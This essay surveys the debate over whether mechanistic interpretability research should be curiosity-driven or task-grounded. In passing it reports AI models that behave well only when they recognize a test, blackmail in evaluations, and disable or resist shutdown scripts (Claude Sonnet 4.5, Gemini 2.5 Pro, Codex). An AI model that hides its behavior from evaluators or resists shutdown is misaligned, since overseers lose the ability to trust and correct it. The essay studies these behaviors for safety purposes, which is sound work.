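# Defenses of curiosity-driven basic science against task-grounded interpretability

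## The dispute over how interpretability research should be guided

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. To build a large language model, engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network predicts text well. The network develops strategies for solving problems that nobody wrote, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged that its own developers cannot read those strategies. Many people concerned with AI safety took up the subject hoping that looking inside would expose dangers that behavioral tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it.

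Since 2023 critics, including some interpretability researchers, have complained that too much of this work is guided by curiosity. They want it to be guided and judged by practical tasks, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted that view for its own research. In exploratory, or curiosity-driven, research, people study whatever looks puzzling or important in a model, with no practical task fixed in advance. In task-grounded research, they choose, guide or judge the work by success on a downstream task, which is one whose goal does not itself mention interpretability, such as making a model more honest.

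### What researchers look for inside a model

As a small example of interpretability work, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence from its training data. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

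Researchers can settle the question by examining the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. A single neuron, which is one number in a layer, is a poor unit to study because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

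To pull features apart, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations *h* and rewrites it, leaving aside a constant term, as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, or item, from a large learned dictionary, and each *f* is a non-negative number that gives the item's strength in the current text. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ), where *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h* and λ sets how strongly training penalizes the use of dictionary items. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to *h*, and the second pushes most *f* values to zero, so that only a few items are active at once. A researcher then reads the texts on which an item is active and labels it. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the parts of *h* it leaves out get no label.

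For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that has 30 million features. They traced how the features affected one another and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activated features that push the model to say "Austin". A set of connected components like this, which together carry out one identifiable computation, is called a circuit.

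The tracing described the stand-in network, so the circuit was still only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model does use the two-step route, although it also uses a memorized shortcut. Results are usually less clear than this, and the method gave its users satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

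A simpler intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes a component or replaces its activity with an average to see what depends on it.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then checking the description. They distinguish it from methods that start with a concept the researcher already has in mind and look for it in the activations, such as probes and steering vectors. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations from labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then uses to detect the same property elsewhere. A steering vector, in its simplest form, is the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts. Adding or subtracting it while the model runs changes the model's behavior.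 Researchers can use both methods without knowing how the model works internally, and both take little compute.

The most demanding goal in the field is full reverse engineering, which means explaining all, or nearly all, of a network's computation in terms that people can check. Its defenders call it ambitious interpretability. Much of the dispute is about baselines, the simpler methods that a new method has to beat. Common baselines include prompting the model differently and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a modest set of new examples. A correct and ingenious explanation of a model can still be no more useful to the person who found it than rewriting the prompt would have been.

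### The critics' case

People who do interpretability research for the sake of safety want to reduce a danger, and they may not have long to do it. A trained network contains endless structure to study, and researchers can rarely check their explanations against a known answer, so a wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a right one. Measures internal to the field do not help much, because nobody knows how accurately a sparse autoencoder must reconstruct a model's activations before anyone is safer. A downstream task provides a stricter test, such as whether a new method catches more lies than a simpler one. If years of work have produced few tools that an engineer would choose over simpler alternatives, tasks should guide more of the research that follows. This argument does not require exploration to be worthless, and none of the main critics believes that it is.

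Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made an early and influential version of the complaint. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, published in February 2023, Casper (2023) pointed to more than 5,000 interpretability papers and a wide gap between that research and anything engineers used. Casper wrote that exploratory work was good and necessary, but that AI safety was at its core an engineering problem. Three months later, in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Casper attributed the imbalance to the safety community in particular, where the "lion's share" of interpretability work aimed at basic understanding.

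Casper gave Filan several reasons to shift interpretability research toward applications. If powerful systems might arrive soon, many people should be building tools to examine them. The field needed both exploration and applied work, but had tilted toward exploration. Applications also give a signal of progress, even if a muddled one, whereas exploration helps only indirectly, and no one can tell whether it was worthwhile until somebody applies the result. Casper added that people had promised a great deal from basic science around 2017, were promising much the same in 2023, and had made no remarkable advance in between.

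The "lion's share" was an insider's impression, not a count. Casper also granted that the field was young and perhaps still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning its members did not yet agree on what they were looking for. He accepted that a shortage of tools was to be expected at such a stage. Defenders of exploration start from the same premise but disagree with Casper about how long the stage should last.

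Casper wanted interpretability researchers to work differently, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that so many people should be doing interpretability at all. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) criticized prominent interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways the research might reduce risk. Segerie's main objection was that other methods would probably serve any goal of interpretability better. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, Segerie wrote, it would more likely have done so through ordinary prompting. Segerie also argued that interpretability tended to come late, since researchers noticed odd phenomena in training by watching behavior and only afterwards looked inside the model for the cause.

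Segerie's strongest criticism concerned the intended end point of interpretability research. One proposal was to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognizing guns, and that many important abilities, such as hacking or flattery, are behaviors of the whole model rather than single features. Segerie also found full reverse engineering unsatisfactory, because it was unclear what form the finished explanation would take. A readable program with GPT-4's abilities would itself be dangerous to possess, and nobody had specified how detailed an explanation in everyday language would need to be.

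Segerie also argued that interpretability was attracting too many of the newcomers to AI safety. At ARENA, an AI safety training program, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other events. Segerie was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability. He also warned readers that the post erred toward overly strong claims, and closed by saying that some researchers should probably continue working on interpretability.

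In April 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for more interpretability research and looked forward to something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) answered in May, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the goal itself was a mistake. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, and that scientists do not explain such systems from the bottom up; meteorologists, for example, do not follow single molecules.

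Their other theoretical argument is that leading models are too large to compress into an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. If it captures only the main patterns, it leaves out the rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious argument against full reverse engineering, at least if one person must be able to grasp the whole explanation. It is much weaker against partial explanations of particular behaviors, such as the Dallas circuit, which is short because it covers so little.

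Hendrycks and Hiscott backed the theory with a list of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Feature visualizations, images that show what excites a neuron in an image classifier, looked convincing mainly when researchers picked the best ones.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
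- A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence turned out to respond to another kind when researchers switched to a different collection of text.
- A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found that its account held up less well after a slight change in the format of the question.

Hendrycks and Hiscott put the returns so far at close to nothing. That is too harsh, and the list is less damaging than it looks, because saliency maps were never meant to explain a mechanism. Still, defenders of exploration have to account for the fact that each explanation looked good until someone thought of a harder test. Hendrycks and Hiscott would keep some mechanistic research going on a smaller budget and put more effort into representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. This approach reads and adjusts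 patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the underlying circuits.

### Google DeepMind's framework

The critics gained their most important ally on December 1, 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was led by Neel Nanda, whose list Segerie had attacked two years earlier. It said it had stopped pursuing full reverse engineering, citing slow progress, its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and the arrival of models whose behavior was finally worth studying for safety reasons. The team judged past work less harshly than Hendrycks and Hiscott did. It saw real successes, but thought all of them had come from useful but very incomplete understanding.

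Its leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, such as blackmail. The rate of such behavior had dropped to zero, but the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved impeccably whenever it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector for this awareness of being tested, subtracted it while the model ran, and saw misaligned behavior in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind notes that the vector may also have carried some other concept that made the model misbehave, but doubts that this explains the result.

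In the team's framework, a project starts from a North Star, a distant goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping future models from acting differently under test. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the researcher picks a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal. In this example, the proxy task is to suppress the difference in a current model that behaves differently under test. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would change the researcher's mind about progress toward the North Star. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why both parts are necessary. An objective task helps keep insights true, because researchers fool themselves easily, and the North Star helps keep them useful.

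The team allows exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity, as well as "focused" projects, which they guide with a proxy task from the start. An exploratory project should begin somewhere likely to matter, such as the worrying behavior of a real deployed model, and should have a time limit set in advance. The team aims for two weeks. When the time is up, the researcher should look for a proxy task that would confirm any findings, and stop pursuing them if none exists. One extension is acceptable, with its own time limit. The team holds work on toy models, tiny language models and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known property) to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to the systems that matter.

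The confirming task can be as modest as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, as long as the researcher does not state the result purely in interpretability terms. By that standard, the switch from Austin to Sacramento seems to count as confirmation, though its link to any safety goal is weak.

The team's remaining rule, which it calls method minimalism, is to try the simplest method first. Researchers should prompt the model, read its written reasoning, or try a probe or a steering vector before they build anything new. In one investigation, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working on a series of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they rewrote the prompt so that shutdown clearly took priority, the model complied every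 time. They did not need to examine the model's activations to reach this explanation. It may not extend to other models. In later work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The team says it wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives within two to five. It thinks someone who simply wants to understand neural networks would have less use for North Stars but would still need objective tests.

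### Three claims that often run together

Advice to "ground" research in tasks can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one without the others.

The mildest claim for task-grounded interpretability is that tasks should validate findings. However researchers arrive at an idea, they should show that it has an effect outside interpretability's own concepts. Critics of curiosity-driven research have their strongest evidence here, because plausible explanations have often failed under closer inspection.

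A stronger claim is that researchers should pick a goal first and let progress on it decide what they do each day. Evidence of self-deception does not establish this, because it doesn't show whether people who begin with a task find more of value than people who begin with a puzzle. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey, whose team supplied the leading example, accepts tasks as a final check but finds them of little help during the research. The Sonnet work began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward treating its situation as real. Aiming for a higher rate of misbehavior would even have been a mistake, since the researchers were trying to measure that rate honestly. Under its own rules, DeepMind expects a task at the outset only in focused projects.

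The last claim, that more researchers should move to task-driven work, is about the field as a whole. It depends on how many people already do each kind of research and how much one more would add. Casper and the DeepMind team both make this claim, and the DeepMind team applies it to the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. Segerie's version differs in that it would move many of these people out of interpretability altogether.

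Google DeepMind describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and says it need not stop. The team does ask researchers who pursue it to show results on tasks instead of ever more accurate copies of a model's activations, and expects this request to be more controversial. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from the same month, describes the debate as one between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability, but those names leave out a large group of researchers who explore out of curiosity without intending to explain a whole network. Lindsey's team does much of its work this way.

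Defenders of less task-bound research have made three main replies. The first is that the science is too young for benchmarks because, as Richard Ngo argued in response to Segerie's post, big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. The second is that practical tasks can reward shallow methods, which score well without capturing the mechanism behind a behavior. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that what survives is then whatever passed the test, "not whatever produced understanding". The third is that a strong guarantee, meaning a justified bound on what a model will do even on untested inputs, would require full understanding, which Gao (2025) sets as the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

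## The reply that exploration must come before benchmarks

Defenders of curiosity-driven interpretability often answer that the field is too young for anyone to judge it by practical results. A benchmark is a fixed test on which people compare methods by score, and on this view nobody yet knows what such a test should contain. The versions of the argument differ, but most of them rely on steps like these:

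1. To build a useful benchmark, people have to know what they want to measure.
2. Researchers in a young field don't know this yet, because they lack the right concepts.
3. They get those concepts by studying particular cases that puzzle them.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which case studies will matter, or for what.
5. A young field that insists on benchmarks will therefore measure the wrong things, and will discourage the studies that would have revealed the right ones.

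Interpretability's recent history gives some support to the claim that measuring requires concepts. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team and others judged sparse autoencoders largely by their reconstruction error, and the team now regards relying on that metric as a tactical mistake. Defenders of exploration can agree that it was a mistake and argue that the field adopted the metric before it understood what it was measuring. The DeepMind team instead concluded that the metric should have come from outside interpretability.

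Designing a downstream task takes less prior understanding. Eighteenth-century engineers compared steam engines by how much water each could raise with a bushel of coal, long before a theory of heat explained the differences. They only had to agree on how to measure water and coal. Safety researchers often have vaguer targets. David Bau (2025) asks in *In Defense of Curiosity* whether a model with a hidden objective or a censored topic is lying. Lying requires an intent to create a false belief, and tracing that intent inside a model will take more basic research into how models represent what others believe. A benchmark that counted every concealed topic as a lie could reward the wrong detector, so the argument for exploring first is persuasive for targets such as honesty.

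### Galileo and the Venetian glassmakers

Bau runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University. His essay began as a talk in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A workshop there had asked him to respond to Google DeepMind's framework, and he did so with a story about glass. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which let people with poor eyesight go on working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo heard about the device the next year, built one within days, and soon raised its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where Venice had no practical interests, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

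Bau thinks interpretability researchers are in a similar position. For thousands of years humans were the only example of rational thought, and now there is another, which people can inspect neuron by neuron. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if nobody has a practical reason to know.

Bau is defending knowledge for its own sake. He does not say that curiosity will make AI safer sooner. Among his lab's aims, he ranks research that helps people keep learning and understanding in a world full of capable AI ahead of pure science. Google DeepMind addressed its advice to researchers who share its goals, so a person could follow all of it and still agree with Bau that the nature of thought deserves study.

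Bau also revised the published story after a reader named Davi objected that Galileo had not looked up out of idle curiosity, since he had long wrestled with the deepest questions of his time. Bau agreed and added that Copernicus had put the Sun at the center some sixty years earlier and that Galileo found the idea compelling. Another reader suggested that people grow curious about a question when a definite answer finally seems possible. With these corrections, Galileo had a live scientific question and an instrument that could produce evidence about it, with lenses he owed to the spectacle trade. That is fairly close to what DeepMind allows in an exploratory project, apart from the link to safety and the time limit.

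### Breakthroughs that nobody could have planned

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a claim about safety that Bau does not. In his 2023 comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo defending astronomy on practical grounds. He called interpretability the clearest bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough reason to recommend it. Based on Segerie's figures on junior researchers' projects, he also granted that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

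Ngo returned to the argument in a comment on Google DeepMind's framework. DeepMind wants focused projects to start from a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the work would lead to a better outcome. Ngo replied that it is almost impossible to supply one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before working out the theories, and that requiring their plans to produce results within ten years would have made things worse. Ngo called this the provocative version of his view. The milder version is that constantly reasoning about impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind much important science.

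In the same comment, Ngo complained that a generation of AI safety researchers had become "marginalist", content with small steps that could never solve the whole problem. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the great majority of progress in the world comes from small steps, so anyone who thinks they could succeed in AI safety should lean toward them. Ngo then regretted the word and explained that he objected less to engineering that tries to fix misaligned models than to work that only gathers evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would drift from engineering into persuasion. He wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know beforehand whether a solution worked. Shah stood by his claim about engineering, and noted that they were using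 "engineering" to include much of what most people call science.

By the end, Ngo and Shah disagreed more about risk than about curiosity. Ngo thinks engineering-style safety work reduces danger only with luck and can easily do harm, and he counts mechanistic interpretability as one of about two areas of AI safety that seem reliably good. Shah accepts that any such effort might backfire but expects the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. Their dispute depends little on whether anyone can foresee the uses of a breakthrough. Ngo also selects projects in advance, based on whether they might reveal something basic.

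Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had driven AI progress for decades and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and more easily measured results. If that is right, the precedent is awkward for both sides, because machine learning researchers pursued higher scores and built systems that work extraordinarily well but that nobody understands.

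### Darwin and the crops

A third version came up in an exchange about theoretical research with Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a nonprofit that is trying to define mathematically what it means to explain a network's behavior. Hilton wrote that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat baselines on downstream tasks. He called the field largely unproven, and said the same of every alignment method not yet in use at AI companies, including ARC's own.

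Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to interpretability from mathematics, accepted the facts but rejected the standard. By that standard, he wrote, Darwin would get no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops, and relativity would count as unproductive until the atomic bomb. He proposed asking instead whether interpretability researchers have learned how networks work inside, or have made principled predictions that could turn out false, and he thought they plainly had. One reader found some of his examples unimpressive, such as the evidence that models represent more things than they have dimensions, arguing that people would have predicted this without looking inside a model.

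Unlike Bau and Ngo, Vaintrob keeps an external test and changes only what it measures. The Darwin example fits his argument well. In 1862 Darwin examined a Madagascan orchid with nectar at the bottom of a tube about a foot long, and predicted that a moth existed with a tongue of that length. Entomologists described one in 1903. The theory had passed a test that did not depend on practical benefits such as better crops.

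Vaintrob was also criticizing ARC at the time for building a large research plan on a mathematical idea that it had barely tried on real networks. He thinks good theory usually comes from studying particular systems. In his example, physicists noticed that quite different materials behave alike in certain conditions, which led them to some of the most useful mathematics in physics. He doubts they would have got far by analyzing magnets in general, without working up from real cases and applications. The example is good support for the claim that case studies supply concepts, but it leaves open whether researchers should choose cases out of puzzlement or practical need. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, he recommends filling in the blank areas of the map before choosing a route, and adds that people should perhaps not spend time on its far corners, though he doesn't say how to recognize them.

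### What the historical examples can show

Everyone in these stories succeeded, which is why people still tell them. Newton followed the same open-ended curiosity into alchemy and wrote roughly a million words on it, but people don't cite that work as a reason to leave researchers alone. To show that curiosity is the better guide, a defender would need to know how often curiosity-driven projects fail and how often people with a practical aim discover something fundamental. Bau, Ngo and Vaintrob don't give either figure. Fundamental discoveries with practical origins are also easy to find. Sadi Carnot, for example, laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824 by asking how much work a steam engine could get out of its heat.

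Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Astronomers were already useful to navigators and calendar makers in Galileo's day, and within a few years he was offering the Spanish crown a way to find longitude at sea using the moons of Jupiter. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons, cattle and garden plants because breeders had shown how far selection could change a species, so he drew on agriculture before his work contributed anything to it.

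The argument has some force despite survivorship bias. If a few discoveries are worth far more than all the others, society may do well to fund many failures, and examples of enormous successes are then relevant even without a count of the failures. The Google DeepMind team says this may be true of basic science. Its members disagree about how much weight to give the point but agree that some part of the field should work this way. They add that the hard part is identifying the great ideas, since persisting for months with a bad idea feels much like persisting with a good one.

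The examples also suggest a long wait between theory and application. Forty years passed between special relativity and the atomic bomb, and Vaintrob remarks that the gap was often much longer in early mathematics and physics. If the historical comparison is accurate, it implies that the largest benefits of free exploration would arrive too late for anyone who shares Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon.

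### Whether the field is immature

All versions of the argument assume that interpretability is a young science without settled concepts. Casper and many others call it "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods, and standards for what counts as a contribution. In Kuhn's account, once researchers in a new field agree on a paradigm, they do "normal science", which means solving puzzles within it. When enough puzzles remain unsolved, the field enters a crisis and eventually adopts a new paradigm.

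Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, denies that the field was ever in the earliest stage. In his view it took nearly everything from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thought through simple networks. This includes the ideas that a network represents things by patterns spread over many neurons and that such patterns can overlap. The methods are also similar. Researchers who collect the texts that most excite an artificial neuron are doing roughly what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 when they looked for the sights that excited single cells in the brain. Ablation resembles experiments that burn or cool a patch of brain tissue. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one for Donald Trump.

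Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, many in machine learning doubted that trained networks contained any understandable structure, so finding any was a contribution. That wave ran into trouble because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Around 2022 researchers settled on superposition as the explanation, and soon afterwards on sparse autoencoders as the tool. Sharkey thinks this second wave reached its own crisis in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary misses features, while a large one splits what looked like one feature into several narrower ones, which suggests that sparsity was the wrong thing to optimize. Results on practical tasks were mixed, and Sharkey thinks one disappointing set finally brought on the crisis.

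If Sharkey is right, researchers already had plenty of concepts, borrowed from neuroscience, and some of them were probably wrong. The field would still need new concepts, and Sharkey tries to supply some by proposing to break a network's weights into separate mechanisms instead of breaking its activations into features. But practical tests did a good deal to convince people that their concepts needed replacing, even while the field was still confused, and this counts against the claim that benchmarks should wait.

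Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on which larger field it belongs to. Someone who sees it as part of machine learning, where it has had to fight for acceptance, could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. The commenter TsviBT asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, asked how the answer should change what anyone does, and Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question had much bearing on action.

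The opposite view gives defenders of exploration less support than they might expect, because an immature field may badly need exploration and still learn little from most of it. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* cites Kuhn's opinion that research before a paradigm is mostly fact-gathering, done more or less at random. It also describes a thought experiment about studying a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a version of it in 2017, using a simulated chip that ran old video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed, but this told them almost nothing about how the chip computes.

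Kuhn also wrote that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that its practitioners have come to see as acute. On that account, hard problems with recognizable solutions help a field mature, so there is no reason to wait until the field is mature before posing them.

### Two fears about interpretability findings

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, worries that research in his field may produce explanations that look convincing but do not describe what the network does, or insights that are true but unimportant. Both worries apply especially to exploration.

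As an example of an unimportant finding, Marks imagines a researcher studying how GPT-2, an early language model, first turns text into vectors of numbers. The researcher finds that a rounding problem makes the vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times longer than it should be, with no noticeable effect on the model's behavior. The finding is correct, and some people might enjoy it, but no one can use it.

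Less obviously, insights can also be unimportant if they are real steps toward a goal that is still hopelessly far off. Some neuroscientists have long hoped their science would lead to a truth serum. Marks presumes the field has made some progress, but as far as he knows, no serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. An outsider cannot easily tell whether success will take a few more insights or a few thousand.

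Marks asks more researchers, though not all, to show that an insight helps with a downstream task, even a toy one, that people could not do as well without it. He closed a talk in August 2024 with imaginary conversations between Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, and Cleo Craig, the head of AT&T, who wants to know what the work is for. Shannon could answer that the subject is interesting in itself, or that it has applications within information theory. Marks finds both answers weak and suspects that interpretability researchers usually give the first. He would prefer Shannon to name a problem that nobody else can solve, however artificial, because Craig can then at least ask why it matters.

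One reader sided with the Shannon who appeals to interest, arguing that information theory proved useful far beyond telephones and that its elegance was the best sign that it would. But a lot of elegant mathematics has no known use. A first successful application is better evidence than elegance that a theory will be widely useful, although once a theory has several applications, its elegance may be better evidence than one more application would be.

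### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

Marks's favorite example of an illusory insight is the saliency map, one of the disappointments on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list. To make a simple one for an image classifier, a researcher calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. For a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the outline, eye and beak, making it seem that the network used the same features a birdwatcher would.

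In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied several such methods to networks whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a network can't recognize a bird, but some of the methods still produced maps that looked as convincing as before, apparently because they picked out edges in the photograph, which are there whatever the network has learned. Other methods passed the test. Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Marks that researchers had once used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had the correct label written on them. So a method with a poor record may still turn up something true, but a person can't tell from a single map whether it has.

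*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general problem and takes its name from a case in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The error came from testing so many spots. If a researcher runs 100 independent tests where there is no real effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about five tests will pass. The probability that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The usual correction is to require much stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

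*The Dead Salmons* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis found many places where its activations appeared to vary with whether a review was positive or negative. A correction for the number of tests would remove most of these, as it did for the salmon. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance, and that result was not a statistical accident. Random weights scramble a sentence without destroying the information in it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words like "awful". The probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether a trained network uses it.

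Other researchers have applied the field's main tools (sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and some intervention-based methods) to random networks and obtained plausible explanations. These results show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence on its own, though they do not prove that explanations of trained networks are wrong.

### Checking a finding without a practical task

The same experiments suggest a reply to Marks, because they exposed the problem with the saliency maps without using a practical application. A researcher can run the method on the trained network and on *B* randomized copies, and count the number *k* of copies that score at least as high as the trained network. Then (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1) estimates how often a network that has learned nothing would score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, the estimate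 is 1/21, or a little under 5%. Researchers can also answer more specific questions by randomizing a single block of layers or using a half-trained version of the network. Many of these controls take little compute and need no retraining.

Predictions are the other safeguard. A researcher who claims to know how a model works can predict what will happen after an intervention, or on kinds of text that nobody has examined. The prediction must be one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. The Dallas circuit passed a fairly demanding test of this sort when the model's answer switched from Austin to Sacramento. The Google DeepMind team also accepts such predictions, so it and Vaintrob largely agree on this point, although he might seem to oppose the team.

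These checks reduce the fear of illusory insights but do not remove it. Marks notes that researchers have mostly invented controls after an illusion fooled them, and that each new type of claim tends to appear before anyone knows how to test it. A downstream task can expose an illusory insight even if nobody has thought of the right control, because the insight should fail when people try to use it.

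*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks a low bar for a further reason. Several incompatible explanations may all beat a random network. Suppose that a researcher asks questions *q* about a network, such as what it would output with a certain component switched off, and that an explanation *e* predicts an answer to each. The error of the explanation is

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts)

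where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the questions are enough to identify it. Often several tie. A network may contain two routes to the same answer, either of which is sufficient. One researcher finds the first route, another finds the second, and each can show that their route produces the answer alone. Only someone who thinks of blocking both routes, separately and together, will see the whole arrangement. Asking more varied questions can break such ties, and better statistics on the old questions cannot.

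The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. That is fair as long as researchers present the results as hypotheses. The paper also warns that a practical benchmark with no control and no estimate of uncertainty can produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") too, so using downstream tasks doesn't remove the need for controls.

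None of these safeguards addresses the fear of unimportant insights. The rounding problem in GPT-2 would pass all of them, even though it is inconsequential. A network with random weights would not show the same quirk for "tough luck", other researchers could confirm it, and its discoverer could predict the length of the list to five decimal places.

An explorer who argues that a finding matters has to appeal to something besides its truth. Bau can appeal to old questions about thought, which is a complete answer for someone who wants to understand minds. Ngo can appeal to the hope that basic knowledge of intelligence will make AI safer, but that hope applies equally to every basic finding, so it gives little help in choosing among them. Marks's toy tasks are not a full answer either. He admits that a listener may still wonder why a toy problem is worth solving, and he expects to rely partly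 on arguments about which problems future AI systems will pose.

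## What exploratory studies have produced

Interpretability now has a short record of its own exploratory work, whereas the examples of Galileo and Darwin can only suggest what curiosity might do for the field. In several recent projects, researchers began with an open question and ended with something of practical use. If exploration has to come first, they could not have named the useful task at the start, and this seems to be true of some of these projects.

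### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models in honeypots, staged situations in which a model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, gives results for a set of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test.

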